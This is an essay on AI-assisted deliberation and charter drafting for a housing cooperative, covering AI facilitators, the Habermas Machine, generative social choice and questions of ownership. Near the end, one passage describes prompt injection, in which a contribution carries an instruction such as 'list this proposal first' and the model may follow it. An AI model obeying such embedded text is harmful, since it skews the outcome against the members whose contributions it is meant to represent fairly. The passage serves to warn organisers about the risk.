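A charter contains many numbers, such as terms of office, voting thresholds and the length of a suspension. Suppose most members think two weeks is long enough to suspend someone from the chat, but one suggests six months. If the system reports that proposals range from two weeks to six months, three months may start to look like a compromise. To avoid this, the system can ask each member privately for a figure, wait until everyone has answered, and then publish how many people chose each one. When it repeats a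 proposal, it should also keep any doubt expressed by the member who made it, and link to the original message so that the member can correct any errors.

### Outside the laboratory

Software can also moderate a discussion without writing summaries or acting as a facilitator. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a platform that Stanford University developed for deliberative polls and now uses more widely. It puts people in groups of ideally 8 to 15, manages who speaks next, moves the group through an agenda and nudges people to speak. It has no moderator persona because its designers want the group to take responsibility for the conversation. The approach dates back to at least 2018, as *Reason Against the Machine* (2021) mentions a platform from that year on which a bot enforced a speaking queue.

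A queue cannot misreport anyone's proposal, and members can easily see whether it is fair. But it can't be used to find out what the treasurer fears. The chapter is about the platform's design, so it is weak evidence that the platform improves discussion. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) describes one way to test this. A language model rates what people say, human annotators check a sample of its ratings, and the researchers compare statements that followed a nudge with ones that did not. The comparison needs care because the nudges go to quiet participants, who may differ from the rest in other ways.

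Camden Council in London tried a mixture of people and software to discuss adult social care in Waves, a digital democracy programme led by the think tank Demos. According to the council's *Who Cares?* (2026), more than 1,200 residents answered an opening question online in autumn 2025. The organisers then invited a representative panel of 50 to online sessions; 41 attended, and 30 of them returned for the final phase. By March 2026 they had produced a list of what residents expect from individuals, the community, care workers, the council and the national government. The panel had set the threshold for consensus at 73 per cent support, and the final expectations received between 83 and 97 per cent.

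This was closer to writing a constitution than either experiment was, because people spent months working out what different parties owe one another. But the text was a set of recommendations on one public service, and the council had the final say on how to use it.

Each small group had a trained facilitator for part of the panel's discussions. For the rest, the groups mostly ran themselves, and the software prompted anyone who had not spoken. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, one of the organisers recalls that some of the groups without a facilitator sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Between 83 and 93 per cent of participants said they had opportunities to share their views in the sessions without facilitators. One participant reported that two others had hardly spoken and seemed nervous. Several found 10 to 15 minutes too long for a discussion, although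 the organiser says conversation rarely dries up that soon with a trained facilitator. Demos is undecided about running groups without one.

These are an organiser's impressions, and the council's report is also an organiser's account. The first organiser was initially sceptical of self-run groups, which makes the praise somewhat more credible. But the same people experienced both formats, and neither account compares how much each person spoke. Someone can agree that they had the opportunity to speak and still have said nothing. The software for the opening phase could predict how residents would vote on statements they had not seen, but the council chose not to use those predictions because the provider had not resolved its technical questions. That decision is more informative than the survey, and a cooperative should make sure that its supplier agreement leaves it free to do the same.

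None of these studies shows whether an AI system would run the committee's meetings as well as a trained person, which is what the committee would most like to know. Alsobay's human facilitators were untrained strangers with a paragraph of instructions, so they set a low bar. Parisi had no human facilitators, and Camden did not assign people at random to one format or the other.

### When models deliberate without people

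Some of the doubt about AI facilitators comes from how models behave when they discuss a question among themselves. Flechtner measured groups of five AI agents with the Deliberative Reason Index, which rises when people who share reasons also share conclusions. With detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the agents' index rose by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in human assemblies on the same topics. Their index rose most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

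The agents seldom defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to disagree, they were usually developing different parts of the same view. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave them opposing outlooks based on the answers of real assembly members. The agents then started further apart than people do, but their index did not improve. They came to agree more on the considerations but left their preferences as they were, whereas people in the assemblies had mostly brought their preferences into line with considerations they shared.

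These agents were off-the-shelf models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. None of them was facilitating, and a model that participates poorly in a discussion could still facilitate one well. Flechtner himself accepts that models can help with translation, logistics, questions that prompt people to reflect, and handling breaches of a discussion's rules. He objects to treating a model's contribution as a position that already integrates different perspectives.

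His results still suggest which parts of the job need more supervision. A model can keep a queue or prompt speakers for reasons without understanding the dispute deeply. It needs a deeper understanding to notice that nobody has spoken for the members in arrears, or to tell whether the treasurer and his critic mean the same thing by "accountability". A system that tends to mistake two positions for one may announce common ground too early. People should therefore make those judgements, or at least check them. The committee also can't treat a courteous transcript as proof that a pilot meeting went well, since the agents were courteous too. It would learn more from private surveys before and after the meeting.

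### A process that lasts months

Asking people by name for what they know will probably still help in a long process because the method is simple, but the effect may wear off. Alsobay and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people who feel uncomfortable with an AI facilitator's criticism may explain it away. A reminder that works in the first week may also be easy to ignore by the tenth. The preference for having a facilitator is even less certain to last, because it may partly reflect novelty.

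The failures to improve decisions or agreement apply less well to a cooperative. Ten minutes gives people little time to absorb a surprising fact, whereas members of a cooperative can think about it overnight, check the records of past meetings and ask the treasurer. The extra time could give a facilitator more chances to help, or leave it less to do.

Steering is harder to predict. Over several months, the full record soon becomes unwieldy, so a system may work from its own earlier summaries. A figure it repeated in March could then reach the draft in June, when nobody remembers who suggested it. But members have months to notice, and they can make this easier by approving a short record after each meeting and having the system work from that instead of its own notes.

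Members will also learn how the system works, and they will have more time to exploit it than strangers who talk for five minutes. A member who realises that the facilitator repeats every figure could propose a two-year suspension to make six months look mild. Parisi and colleagues mention this kind of gaming as a risk. Much of the discussion will also take place on the stairs, where no system can read it. The facilitator may then mistake a settled agreement for a hasty one, or miss a quarrel until it reaches the chat.

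The committee could first try the system on a less important subject, such as parking, and check whom it calls on, what it repeats and what it leaves out. For the evening on free speech and harassment, the committee would do better with a human chair whom both camps accept, while the software manages the speaking queue and keeps the record.

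## Turning discussion into agreed text

After its evening on free speech and harassment, the cooperative will have a record of people's reasons and perhaps a few proposed rules, but it will not have a charter until somebody writes text that at least 40 members vote for. Some researchers have tried using language models to find one statement that a whole group can accept. Others have tried using them to find a short set of statements that together represent the group's different views. Both kinds of text are easier to write than an enforceable clause.

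### How the Habermas Machine works

In October 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced a system called the Habermas Machine in a *Science* article, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind. The system wrote statements for groups of up to five people, who never spoke to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes.

1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, with reasons.
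2. A language model receives all the paragraphs and writes many candidate group statements, each meant to express what the members have in common.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts from each member's paragraph how much that member would agree with each candidate. The system converts these predictions into a ranking for each member.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks out the leading candidates.
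5. The members rank the leading candidates themselves, and the overall winner goes back to the group.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The first model uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the system and the members rank these in the same way.
7. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The researchers had trained both models on the responses of earlier participants. When they removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, the predicted election, which estimates what people would accept, contributed most to statements that groups endorsed, more than fluent writing did. The reward model was based on Chinchilla, an already dated DeepMind model from 2022, yet it predicted preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since, so that comparison may no longer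 hold.

### The voting step, with five members

Suppose five members of the cooperative are choosing a clause on posts about officers. Clause A sets no limit, B allows each member one post a day, and C lets a moderator hide posts.

| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

A and C tie with two first-choice votes each, and B comes last with one. If the group eliminated B and transferred its vote, A would win by 3 to 2.

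The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze rule, which compares options in pairs. Three members prefer B to A (the two who put C first and the one who put B first), and three prefer B to C. Under the Schulze rule, an option that beats every other option in these comparisons always wins, so B wins even though it has the fewest first places.

Sometimes no option beats all the others. Suppose that in a vote of the whole cooperative, A beats B by 40 to 20, B beats C by 35 to 25, and C beats A by 33 to 27. The Schulze rule then compares chains of victories, measuring each chain's strength by the number of winning votes in its narrowest victory. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 35, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 33, so A ranks above C. A's direct win over B has a strength of 40, while the chain from B through C to A has a strength of 33, so A also ranks above B and wins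 the vote.

The Habermas Machine uses predicted rankings to decide which statements members see, and in a small group one wrong prediction can change the result. If the reward model wrongly predicted the order A, B, C for the member who put B first, A would beat both B and C by 3 to 2. A committee comparing three clauses has no reason to take that risk, since its members can rank them in a minute. Predictions are useful when there are more candidates than anyone would want to read.

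Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, go further and want language models kept well away from formal democratic decisions. They think people with competing interests need fair and transparent procedures, and that a model should not replace them. Predicting votes to choose among drafts is a more limited use than predicting them to adopt a charter, but the first could turn into the second if the committee began to treat a high predicted score as a sign of consent.

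The Schulze rule also finds only the best option on the list, which may not be good enough. B beat each of its rivals with three votes out of five, or 60 per cent, but the cooperative's charter needs two-thirds, so B would still have to be put to a separate vote.

### What the experiments found

The experiments for the *Science* article had 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. Of these, 439 took part in a comparison of the machine with human mediators, in which one participant in each group acted as the mediator and wrote a statement for the others. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The machine produced a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

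A 56 per cent preference is a modest lead, and the mediators were ordinary participants, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with a professional. Tessler and several colleagues later wrote that the system's main promise was that it could save time, treat people fairly and work at scale.

The critiques improved the text. Groups approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people spent. Members' positions also moved closer together. The researchers tested whether any slant in the statements could explain which way people moved, and found no relationship. This is somewhat reassuring, though such a test could easily miss a small influence.

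To see whose views ended up in the text, the researchers used an encoder, the same type of software that sorted Chile's consultation responses by meaning. In the first round of statements, majority and minority opinions had weight roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, minority opinions had more than proportional weight. This may be because people who already liked a draft had little to add, while dissenters explained their objections.

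Giving dissenters extra weight could help a committee that needs two-thirds of the votes, since it still has to win over the people who object. It also gives members a reason to exaggerate their objections. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on people reporting their views sincerely, and that some may learn to manipulate it with repeated use.

The researchers repeated the study as a virtual citizens' assembly, with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. The machine worked about as well as it had with paid online participants, and on some topics the views of different groups moved in the same direction. The representative sample removes one doubt about the results, but the statements were not binding, so it is still unclear whether the machine would work as well if they were.

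The Habermas Machine has had more influence as a design than as a product. By October 2025 it was still not available to the public, and only its designers had tested it, though they did release their questions and data. *Supernotes* (De et al., 2024) borrows the approach to combine several Community Notes into one that people with different views are likely to find helpful.

### A set of statements instead of one

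A statement that everyone accepts can hide how divided a group is. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes a method that produces a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. Each statement expresses a complete point of view, and the slate should represent groups in proportion to their size. Unlike Polis, which can only select from statements participants wrote, the method can write new ones.

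The method asks a language model to do two things. One is to predict how highly a given member would rate a given statement. The other is to write the statement that a certain number of members would rate as highly as possible. For a slate of five statements and 60 members, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model writes a statement that aims for the highest possible rating from the 12 members who would like it best. More exactly, it maximises the twelfth-highest rating.
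2. The model predicts every member's rating of the statement. The 12 with the highest predicted ratings become the people this statement represents, and they leave the pool.
3. The procedure repeats with the remaining 48 members, then 36, and so on until there are five statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure satisfies a standard they call balanced justified representation, provided that the model does both tasks perfectly. Suppose there are *n* members and *k* statements, and each statement represents *n*/*k* members, rounded up or down. The slate fails the standard if there is a group of members, a possible statement and a rating θ such that:

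- the group has at least *n*/*k* members,
- every member of the group would give the possible statement a rating of at least θ, and
- every member of the group would rate the statement that represents them below θ.

The standard forbids ignoring any group that is large enough to deserve a statement and united enough to agree on one. It covers every statement anyone could write, including those nobody has thought of.

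The proof for the cooperative is by contradiction. Suppose 12 members would all rate some statement at least 4 out of 5, but all ended up with statements they rate below 4. All 12 were still in the pool at the start of the round in which the first of them left, so the model could have written the statement they all like. The statement it chose must therefore have had a twelfth-highest rating of at least 4, which means that all 12 people who left in that round rated it 4 or higher. At least one of them belonged to the group, which contradicts the assumption that every member ended up with a statement they rate below 4, so no such group can exist.

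The guarantee can be met for a united group of 12 if just one member has a good enough statement, even if the other 11 do badly. It also does not cover groups smaller than *n*/*k*. The eight members in arrears are too few to be guaranteed one of five statements, although a slate of eight would lower the threshold to 7.5 members and include them. The committee's choice of slate length therefore determines the size of the smallest minority that the guarantee covers.

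Fish and colleagues tested the procedure on abortion policy. They collected free-text opinions from 100 US residents and turned them into five statements. They then recruited another 100 people and matched each statement to 20 of them. Of the new participants, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. Testing the slate on new participants showed that it could represent people who had not contributed to it. An earlier pilot applied the same approach to the question of how far chatbots should adapt to individual users.

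The pilot supports using the method to describe opinion, but a person can feel exceptionally well represented on a list and still lose the vote that follows.

### How far the guarantee depends on predictions

The proof no longer works when the model's predictions are imperfect. If the model overestimates how much someone likes a statement, that person leaves the pool with a statement they dislike and loses their claim to a better one. The sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), proves a weaker guarantee that allows for such errors. Its two allowances grow with the model's errors. The first, *d*, is how many times larger a group must be before it has a valid complaint. The second, *b*, is how far the members' ratings of their assigned statements must fall below a rating they would all have given another statement.

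For a slate of five statements of equal length, setting *d* to 1.5 and *b* to 1 raises the minimum size of a group that can have a complaint from 12 members to 18. Such a group has a complaint only if there is some other statement that every member would rate more than one level above their own. A group of 15 has no protection, even if its members are united.

People can run the procedure without knowing how large the model's errors are, but then they do not know how strong its guarantee is either. The cooperative could estimate the errors by having members rate a sample of statements and comparing their ratings with the model's predictions. It should also check whose ratings the model gets wrong. Tessler and colleagues warn that a model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, and an average over all 60 members could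 hide this.

The sequel also lets organisers limit the length of the whole slate, for example to 100 words. Suppose nine people hold one opinion, one person holds the opposite, and each opinion has a ten-word statement. A slate with just those two statements gives both opinions equal space, which Boehmer and colleagues call highly misleading. Their standard would give the nine people's opinion 90 of the 100 words. They report that their software did better than four simpler methods on existing drug reviews and a Polis conversation. In those tests, though, a model estimated how satisfied the writers would have been.

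National processes face a further limit because the request for a new statement has to include everybody's opinions, so it grows with the number of participants. Fish and colleagues show that random samples can be enough if people's preferences follow certain regular patterns, but that the problem is unavoidable in general. The cooperative, with 60 members, is small enough to avoid it.

### Preambles, rights clauses and reports of dissent

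A single agreed statement usually suits a preamble, because a preamble's main purpose is to say what a community has in common, but it can also acknowledge differences. The preamble to Poland's 1997 constitution addresses both citizens who believe in God as the source of truth and justice and those who derive the same values from other sources. An AI system that kept only the beliefs everyone shared might have left out religion, and with it the sentence that acknowledges both groups.

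Courts may give a preamble legal force, even though people sometimes treat preambles as decoration. In 1971 France's Constitutional Council struck down part of a law restricting new associations, based on principles that the constitution's preamble refers to. Until then, few lawyers had expected the preamble to limit parliament. If the cooperative wants a warm opening paragraph that nobody can use in a complaint, it should state that limit in the charter.

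A representative set of statements cannot serve as a rights clause because members need one rule on posting that applies to everyone. A single statement with wide support is a better starting point, but wide support is a poor test of a right, as the clause on members in arrears shows. A set of statements can help earlier, when drafters want to know which protections different groups care about.

A set of statements is the obvious choice for a report of dissent. Members who vote against the charter may want a record of their reasons, and future members may need it when they consider an amendment. Giving each objection space in proportion to its number of supporters works badly here, because one person's unusual objection can turn out to be the important one. The proportional slate alone would therefore not be a full record of dissent, but the committee could use it to describe the main positions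 and add a list of every other distinct objection, with the number of people who raised it.

The choice between the two methods also affects how much a group learns about itself. A single statement tends to be general, much as Polis's group-aware consensus score tends to favour general statements. Fish and colleagues require one statement to capture a person's whole view because they found that representing a person through several statements would produce slates of vague, inoffensive statements.

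### Is the machine deliberating, or only averaging?

Some critics accept the Habermas Machine's results but object to the approach behind them. *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) called the findings statistically sound but argued that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Palomo Hernández develops the objection further in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), arguing that the machine automates a very narrow idea of deliberation, and that a process in which people only submit and rate opinions in private is not deliberation.

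He mainly objects that participants never argue with each other. They write and rank alone, and the software does everything in between. If people change their minds, it is because they have read a statement designed to be acceptable to them, rather than because another person has given them a reason. He also objects that the machine has to produce an agreement, so the process cannot end with the finding that the group's positions are irreconcilable, even when that is true.

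Palomo Hernández also thinks the name rests on a misunderstanding. Habermas asks people to enter a discussion open to agreement but does not require them to reach it, and in a recent article he calls consensus "unattainable". In his theory, results and procedures must also stay open to challenge. An amendment clause can help keep a constitution open in this way, but only if members remember that the text was a choice.

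Two of the criticisms are weaker. The criticism that the machine adds up preferences in a utilitarian way rests largely on a 2022 predecessor, which averaged people's predicted agreement, whereas the version in *Science* combined rankings. Palomo Hernández also points out that a language model generated the questions from a list the researchers had written, and that they removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. As he concedes, this was a feature of the experiments, and a group could bring its own questions to the same tool.

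Tessler and several colleagues answered many of these points in a later essay on AI mediation. It appeared in August 2025, two months before his article, so it responds to the general criticism rather than to him. They describe the machine as one component of a process in which live discussion takes place elsewhere, and its statements as proposals that people may criticise or reject. They add that common ground can take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would give a later meeting its agenda. They also defend privacy, on the grounds that people who write alone face less pressure to say what others want to hear. In surveys after the experiments, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

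The essay concedes that digital and private formats do little to build trust, empathy and reciprocity, and it leaves open whether people need these to accept a proposal and carry it out over the long term. Palomo Hernández has the better argument about the machine as a complete process, but the reply is persuasive about the machine as a drafting tool, provided that people talk to each other before and after using it. The published experiments did not require them to do so.

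This suggests that the cooperative's members should talk first, with their human chair. The software would then draft a text from the record they have approved, with instructions to mark where there is no common ground. The members would then discuss the draft together in one room, where the treasurer can ask his critic what a sentence means. Private critiques are still useful for anyone who would not speak up there.

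The essay also proposes a way to include far more people. A thousand residents could start at 100 tables of ten, each of which writes a statement. The machine would then look for common ground within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. People could inspect the text at each level, which is an advantage. But the views of a scattered minority could be left out at the first step. If the cooperative's eight members in arrears sat at 12 tables of five, they would be outnumbered at every table unless three of them happened to sit together, and the later rounds would draw only on what the tables had written.

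### From a group statement to a clause

Suppose 55 of the 60 members accept this statement: "Members should be free to question how officers do their work, and nobody should face repeated personal attacks." It is fair to both sides but too vague to enforce, so a drafter has to add what it leaves out.

| Words in the statement | What the clause must settle | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| "free to question" | Where, and whether replies count | In the group chat; replies to an officer do not count |
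| "repeated" | How many posts in what period | More than one a day about the same officer |
| "personal attacks" | Whether accurate criticism is covered | The limit applies whether or not the criticism is accurate |
| "nobody should face" | Who decides, and what happens next | Three members chosen by lot may suspend a member from the chat for up to two weeks |

Each of the drafter's answers can lose votes. If each of the four answers drives away five different members, support falls from 55 to 35 and the clause fails. Members who agree with a statement may therefore reject the clause made from it. The drafter's answers are decisions about content, even when they look like minor edits, so they have to go back to the members.

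Vague wording is sometimes better than precise wording. The United States constitution sets an exact minimum age for presidents, 35, but leaves judges to decide which punishments are "cruel and unusual". Drafters may be vague on purpose, but an AI model that searches for the most acceptable text can introduce vagueness that nobody intended.

A clause must also fit the rest of the constitution. Kenya's 2010 constitution states that no more than two-thirds of the members of any elected public body may be of the same gender. It provides extra seats in county assemblies to correct the balance after an election, but it fixes the number and kinds of seats in the National Assembly and provides no such correction there. Parliament repeatedly failed to pass a law to close the gap, and in 2020 the chief justice advised the president to dissolve it for that reason. The advice led to litigation, and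 parliament stayed in place.

The cooperative could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. One clause limits posts about an officer to one a day, and another gives officers seven days to answer questions about money. If the treasurer misses that deadline, the panel may have to decide whether a critic who has already posted about him that day can post a reminder. Both clauses could win every vote without settling this. The Habermas Machine handles one question at a time, so it would not detect the problem. A slate from generative social choice may contain contradictions by design.

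A language model can search the draft for such clashes and for terms whose meaning changes between clauses. A person with legal experience should still read the draft, since a cooperative's charter has to comply with the law.

*Democratic Policy Development Using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya et al., 2023) describes an attempt to build such a stage into the process of writing policies for how an AI assistant should behave. According to Lazar and Manuali, participants discussed the topic on the platform Remesh and rated one another's statements. A language model summarised the statements with the least disagreement and helped turn them into draft policies. Experts then revised the drafts to make them clearer and account for unusual cases. Participants gave reasons for and against each policy, the organisers revised the text again, and the public voted on each policy and on the whole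 set.

This process is closer to constitution-making than the Habermas Machine is, because the experts' wording went back to the public. But the organisers chose both the experts and the policies that went forward, which gave them a good deal of influence over the text. The cooperative could let each camp name one of the people who revise its draft.

Later readers will also have to interpret the clause. In ten years the group chat may be a different kind of channel, most current members may have moved out, and a new panel may have to decide whether an automated daily reminder counts as a post. Panels and courts often look at why the drafters chose particular words. If a model chose "repeated" because it predicted wide agreement, the only purpose behind the word is what members believed they were approving. The facilitator's record of why the group chose each clause will help if members have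 approved the record's wording and it gives one example that the clause covers and one that it doesn't. For this clause, the record might state that a second post about the garden budget on the same day is over the limit, and that a reply to the secretary's own post is not.

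## Ownership, accountability and consent

Suppose a member objects to the cooperative's newly adopted charter because a machine wrote it. Who drafted the charter matters less than how much say the members had over it. Many associations adopt rules that a lawyer drafted, and nobody concludes that the lawyer governs them. A group can also write every word itself while one forceful neighbour decides what goes in.

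### Three conditions

A text is a community's own if the members understand it, could have changed it, and accepted it by a fair procedure. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold, as could happen with a clause that lets the board spend up to 25 per cent of the annual budget on repairs without asking the members.

Suppose the committee explains the clause in plain language and holds a fair secret ballot, but allows no amendments. The charter passes with 44 votes. Members who wanted a limit of 10 per cent knew what they were voting on, and the committee counted their votes properly, but they could not get that limit into the text.

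Now suppose the committee takes amendments for a month, but this time the clause exempts "non-capital expenditure within the delegated threshold", and the threshold is in an appendix. Most members think the exemption covers things like light bulbs, so they don't realize they might want to change the clause, even though they have the power to.

In a third version, the members understand the clause and have rewritten it twice. The committee leaves the eight members in arrears off the voting list, although no rule yet takes away their vote. The charter gets 36 votes, which is more than two-thirds of the 52 members on the list but less than two-thirds of all 60 members.

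AI makes the first two failures more likely, because a model can produce a finished charter in fluent legal language before anyone has thought of an amendment. It can also translate legal texts into plain words, but this can change their meaning. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes iDem, a European project whose software simplifies official texts. In one example, a sentence giving male life expectancy at birth in Scotland as 76.8 years becomes a statement that baby boys "were expected to live 77 years". The new version is much easier to read, but it turns a summary of death rates in 2018–20 into a forecast for those babies. If members read only the simplified charter, they may vote for something the binding text does not say. The committee can check by asking ten members, chosen by lot, what a clause would allow in a particular case.

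Some practitioners would add the stricter condition that members make sense of the discussion themselves. Chwalisz and colleagues quote a facilitator who called sorting ideas into themes "the heart of the process", and others who noticed the energy in the room drop when AI took over that work. This is evidence about how ownership feels. That feeling matters because people probably take better care of rules they consider their own, but a group can also feel attached to a text whose content somebody steered.

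### Lazar and Manuali's objection

Lazar and Manuali judge four uses of language models by six benefits they see in democracy. They think democracy treats people as equals, gives them control over those who act in their name, lets them practise citizenship, helps opponents accept the result, changes minds through contact with others, and draws on what many people know.

| Use of the model | Possible gain | Main objection |
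|---|---|---|
| Summarising contributions | Officials can take in more of what people send | A summary may invent points or miss rare but important ones |
| Combining opinions into new statements | It may find a compromise | The losing side cannot inspect how the model got there |
| Standing in for voters | Citizens need to do less | Nobody meets an opponent or has a change of heart |
| Facilitating discussion | Mostly harmless | People's time and interest are scarcer than facilitators |

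The objection about the losing side matters most for a constitution. People who lose a majority vote can check the count, which gives them a reason to accept the result. Even a complicated voting rule such as the Schulze rule is a published calculation that anyone can repeat. A consensus statement written by a language model cannot be checked this way. Another run might produce a different statement, and nobody can rule out that a bias or a hidden instruction affected the first. This gives the losers a reason to reject the statement. The same is true of summaries, because almost any summary helps one side more than the other.

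Lazar and Manuali do not think it is enough to ask participants to approve the output afterwards. Participants might be more critical if more were at stake, and they might have preferred another set of statements that nobody showed them.

Their objection is strongest against a system whose output takes effect directly. If the model's text is one proposal among several, and members can amend it and vote on the alternatives, those who lose have been outvoted by their neighbours. The model has still influenced which proposals reached the vote, but that is less power than deciding the result.

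Some of the evidence on summaries is also old, as Lazar and Manuali surveyed the literature in mid-2024 and models have since become better at handling long texts. But their argument about accountability does not depend on error rates. A human summariser can answer for a mistake. The biases of many human summarisers also partly cancel out, whereas one model can repeat the same bias in every consultation that uses it.

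### Whether more people can take part

Supporters of AI answer that it lets far more people take part, which should count for a lot if the alternative is a five-person committee. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), which reviews 50 uses of AI in 22 countries, illustrates the scale. France's 2019 national consultation, the Grand Débat, collected 1.9 million submissions online. At a minute each, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 16 years to read them. In Britain, a consultation with 30,000 responses typically takes 25 analysts three months.

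Software can help with the reading, but it does not give people more time to take part. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. This supports Lazar and Manuali's view that facilitators are not the main bottleneck. *Habermolt* explores using AI representatives to address the problem, but they save people's time by taking them out of the discussion.

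Distrust also keeps people from taking part. According to the OECD, fewer than one in three people think their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. Using AI to read submissions better gives the rest little reason to send one.

AI can help more when language keeps people from taking part. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person citizens' assembly deliberated in seven languages. Software gave each member a summary of the day in their own language after a facilitator had reviewed it. The iDem project found that 92 to 96 per cent of the sentences in the European Parliament and United Nations documents it tested needed simplifying. The project is intended for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants.

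Lazar and Manuali welcome translation and simplification, but mainly in what they call the informal public sphere, where citizens talk and look for information outside official decision-making. That seems too restrictive for a charter, because a member who cannot read the draft is also excluded from the formal decision.

AI may also deter some people from taking part. Sharoff describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not tried such a system. Still, an organiser who uses AI to reach people who struggle with the language could lose people who distrust AI, and should offer a way to take part without it.

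### Tools that build skills and tools that replace them

Chwalisz and colleagues focus more on how taking part affects people than on how many take part. They list seven capacities that deliberation exercises: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. They call these "muscles" because they expect them to weaken without use.

Chwalisz and colleagues use a test from the complexity scientist David Krakauer to sort helpful tools from harmful ones. A tool is "complementary" if people keep the skill when the tool is taken away, as people who learn arithmetic on an abacus do, and "competitive" if the skill fades. Hardly anyone has tested deliberation software this way, so they mostly reason about what would probably happen. They do cite an experiment in which ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading left people performing worse when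 the help stopped.

Some think deliberation loses almost nothing when AI handles tasks such as transcription and translation. They think it loses more when AI writes the first draft of a summary, because participants could have done that thinking, but that this may be worthwhile if participants then revise the draft. In their view, having AI do all the work of making sense of a discussion defeats its purpose.

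One example of a complementary tool is Cartographer, an app used in assemblies in Japan. After an expert has spoken, each participant answers the app's questions about what they think and what they don't yet understand. Each table then looks at its answers together on a screen before anyone starts to argue. Shutaro Aoyama, one of the developers, warns that the order of the questions and the wording of the summaries affect what people think. He describes the worst outcome as "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience), in which the system composes a coherent opinion and returns it to the user as if it were theirs.

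An experiment with 391 small groups offers some support for this kind of tool. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared groups whose members first talked to a chatbot that helped them reflect without directing them, groups whose members first reflected alone, and groups that went straight into discussion. On the Discourse Quality Index, a standard scale for rating discussions, the chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the groups with no preparation and 0.27 higher than those whose members had reflected alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical chatbot group would score higher than about 62 per cent of the unprepared groups. The gain was largest where members disagreed, which is encouraging for drafting a charter.

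Because people used the chatbot before the discussion began, this is a short version of Krakauer's test. It does not measure whether people would discuss things any better at the next meeting if they had no chatbot.

Chwalisz and colleagues classify a tool as competitive if it turns someone's rough notes into a polished contribution. Sharoff recommends a similar use of models, to help people turn personal stories into structured arguments, because institutions tend to ignore contributions in the wrong style. Without such help, a member writing in a third language may not contribute at all. The cooperative could allow it but keep the original story attached, so that neighbours can read what the person wrote. It would be better still if the committee learned to take the story seriously as it is.

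One of the paper's four co-authors runs Dembrane, the company that makes the software used in Esch, and the paper presents that software as a good example. An outside evaluation of the software would be more convincing.

### How a group loses control

A group may meet all three conditions at the start but lose control during months of drafting. One way this happens is through the organiser's prompts. "Summarise what members agree on" and "summarise what still divides members" will produce very different reports from the same transcript, and members who read the report may never see the prompt. The OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation*, a chapter of its 2026 report, warns that models drafting consensus statements may oversimplify a debate and propose a central option that doesn't reflect it.

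The company that supplies the model can change it during the constitution-making process. If the committee tested the system for bias in March and the supplier replaces the model in May, the test no longer provides much evidence about the system in use. Chwalisz and colleagues also worry about depending on a few providers, because prices could jump or a political dispute could cut off access. One solution is to use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so the committee can keep a copy and run it unchanged. This protects against replacement but not against bias, since the developer may not have published the training data.

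AI models work best in languages with a lot of online text to train on, so they may misread or undervalue contributions in other languages. The OECD reports that Iceland's government worked with OpenAI to train GPT-4 in Icelandic, and that Finnish researchers helped build open models for the European Union's official languages. A small association can't do anything like that, but it can have a bilingual member compare some of the original contributions with the system's output.

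Participants can manipulate the system too. The OECD warns of astroturfing, in which someone floods a consultation with contributions that appear to come from many people. A cooperative with a membership list can easily prevent this. It is more exposed to prompt injection, in which a contribution contains an instruction for the model, such as "list this proposal first". The model may follow such an instruction, which a person would immediately recognize as manipulation.

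Finally, those in power can ignore the results of public participation or use only the parts that suit them, as drafters in Chile and Cuba did. The OECD says that AI cannot repair the disconnect between participation and decisions. Of its 50 cases, 32 were pilots or one-off projects, which suggests that few governments have made AI-supported participation a regular part of how they decide.

Its documented cases show smaller failures. The British government built a tool called Consult to find themes in consultation responses and tried it on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Consult identified themes well and sped up the review, but it was less reliable at detecting themes missing from its list, and the analysts wanted more control over some steps. In Cambridge, England, the council used AI to analyse residents' comments on neighbourhood design, and its staff estimated that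 this halved the analysis time. The council also drafted five design principles from the first round of responses and asked residents to comment on them. This probably did more for residents' sense of ownership than the software did.

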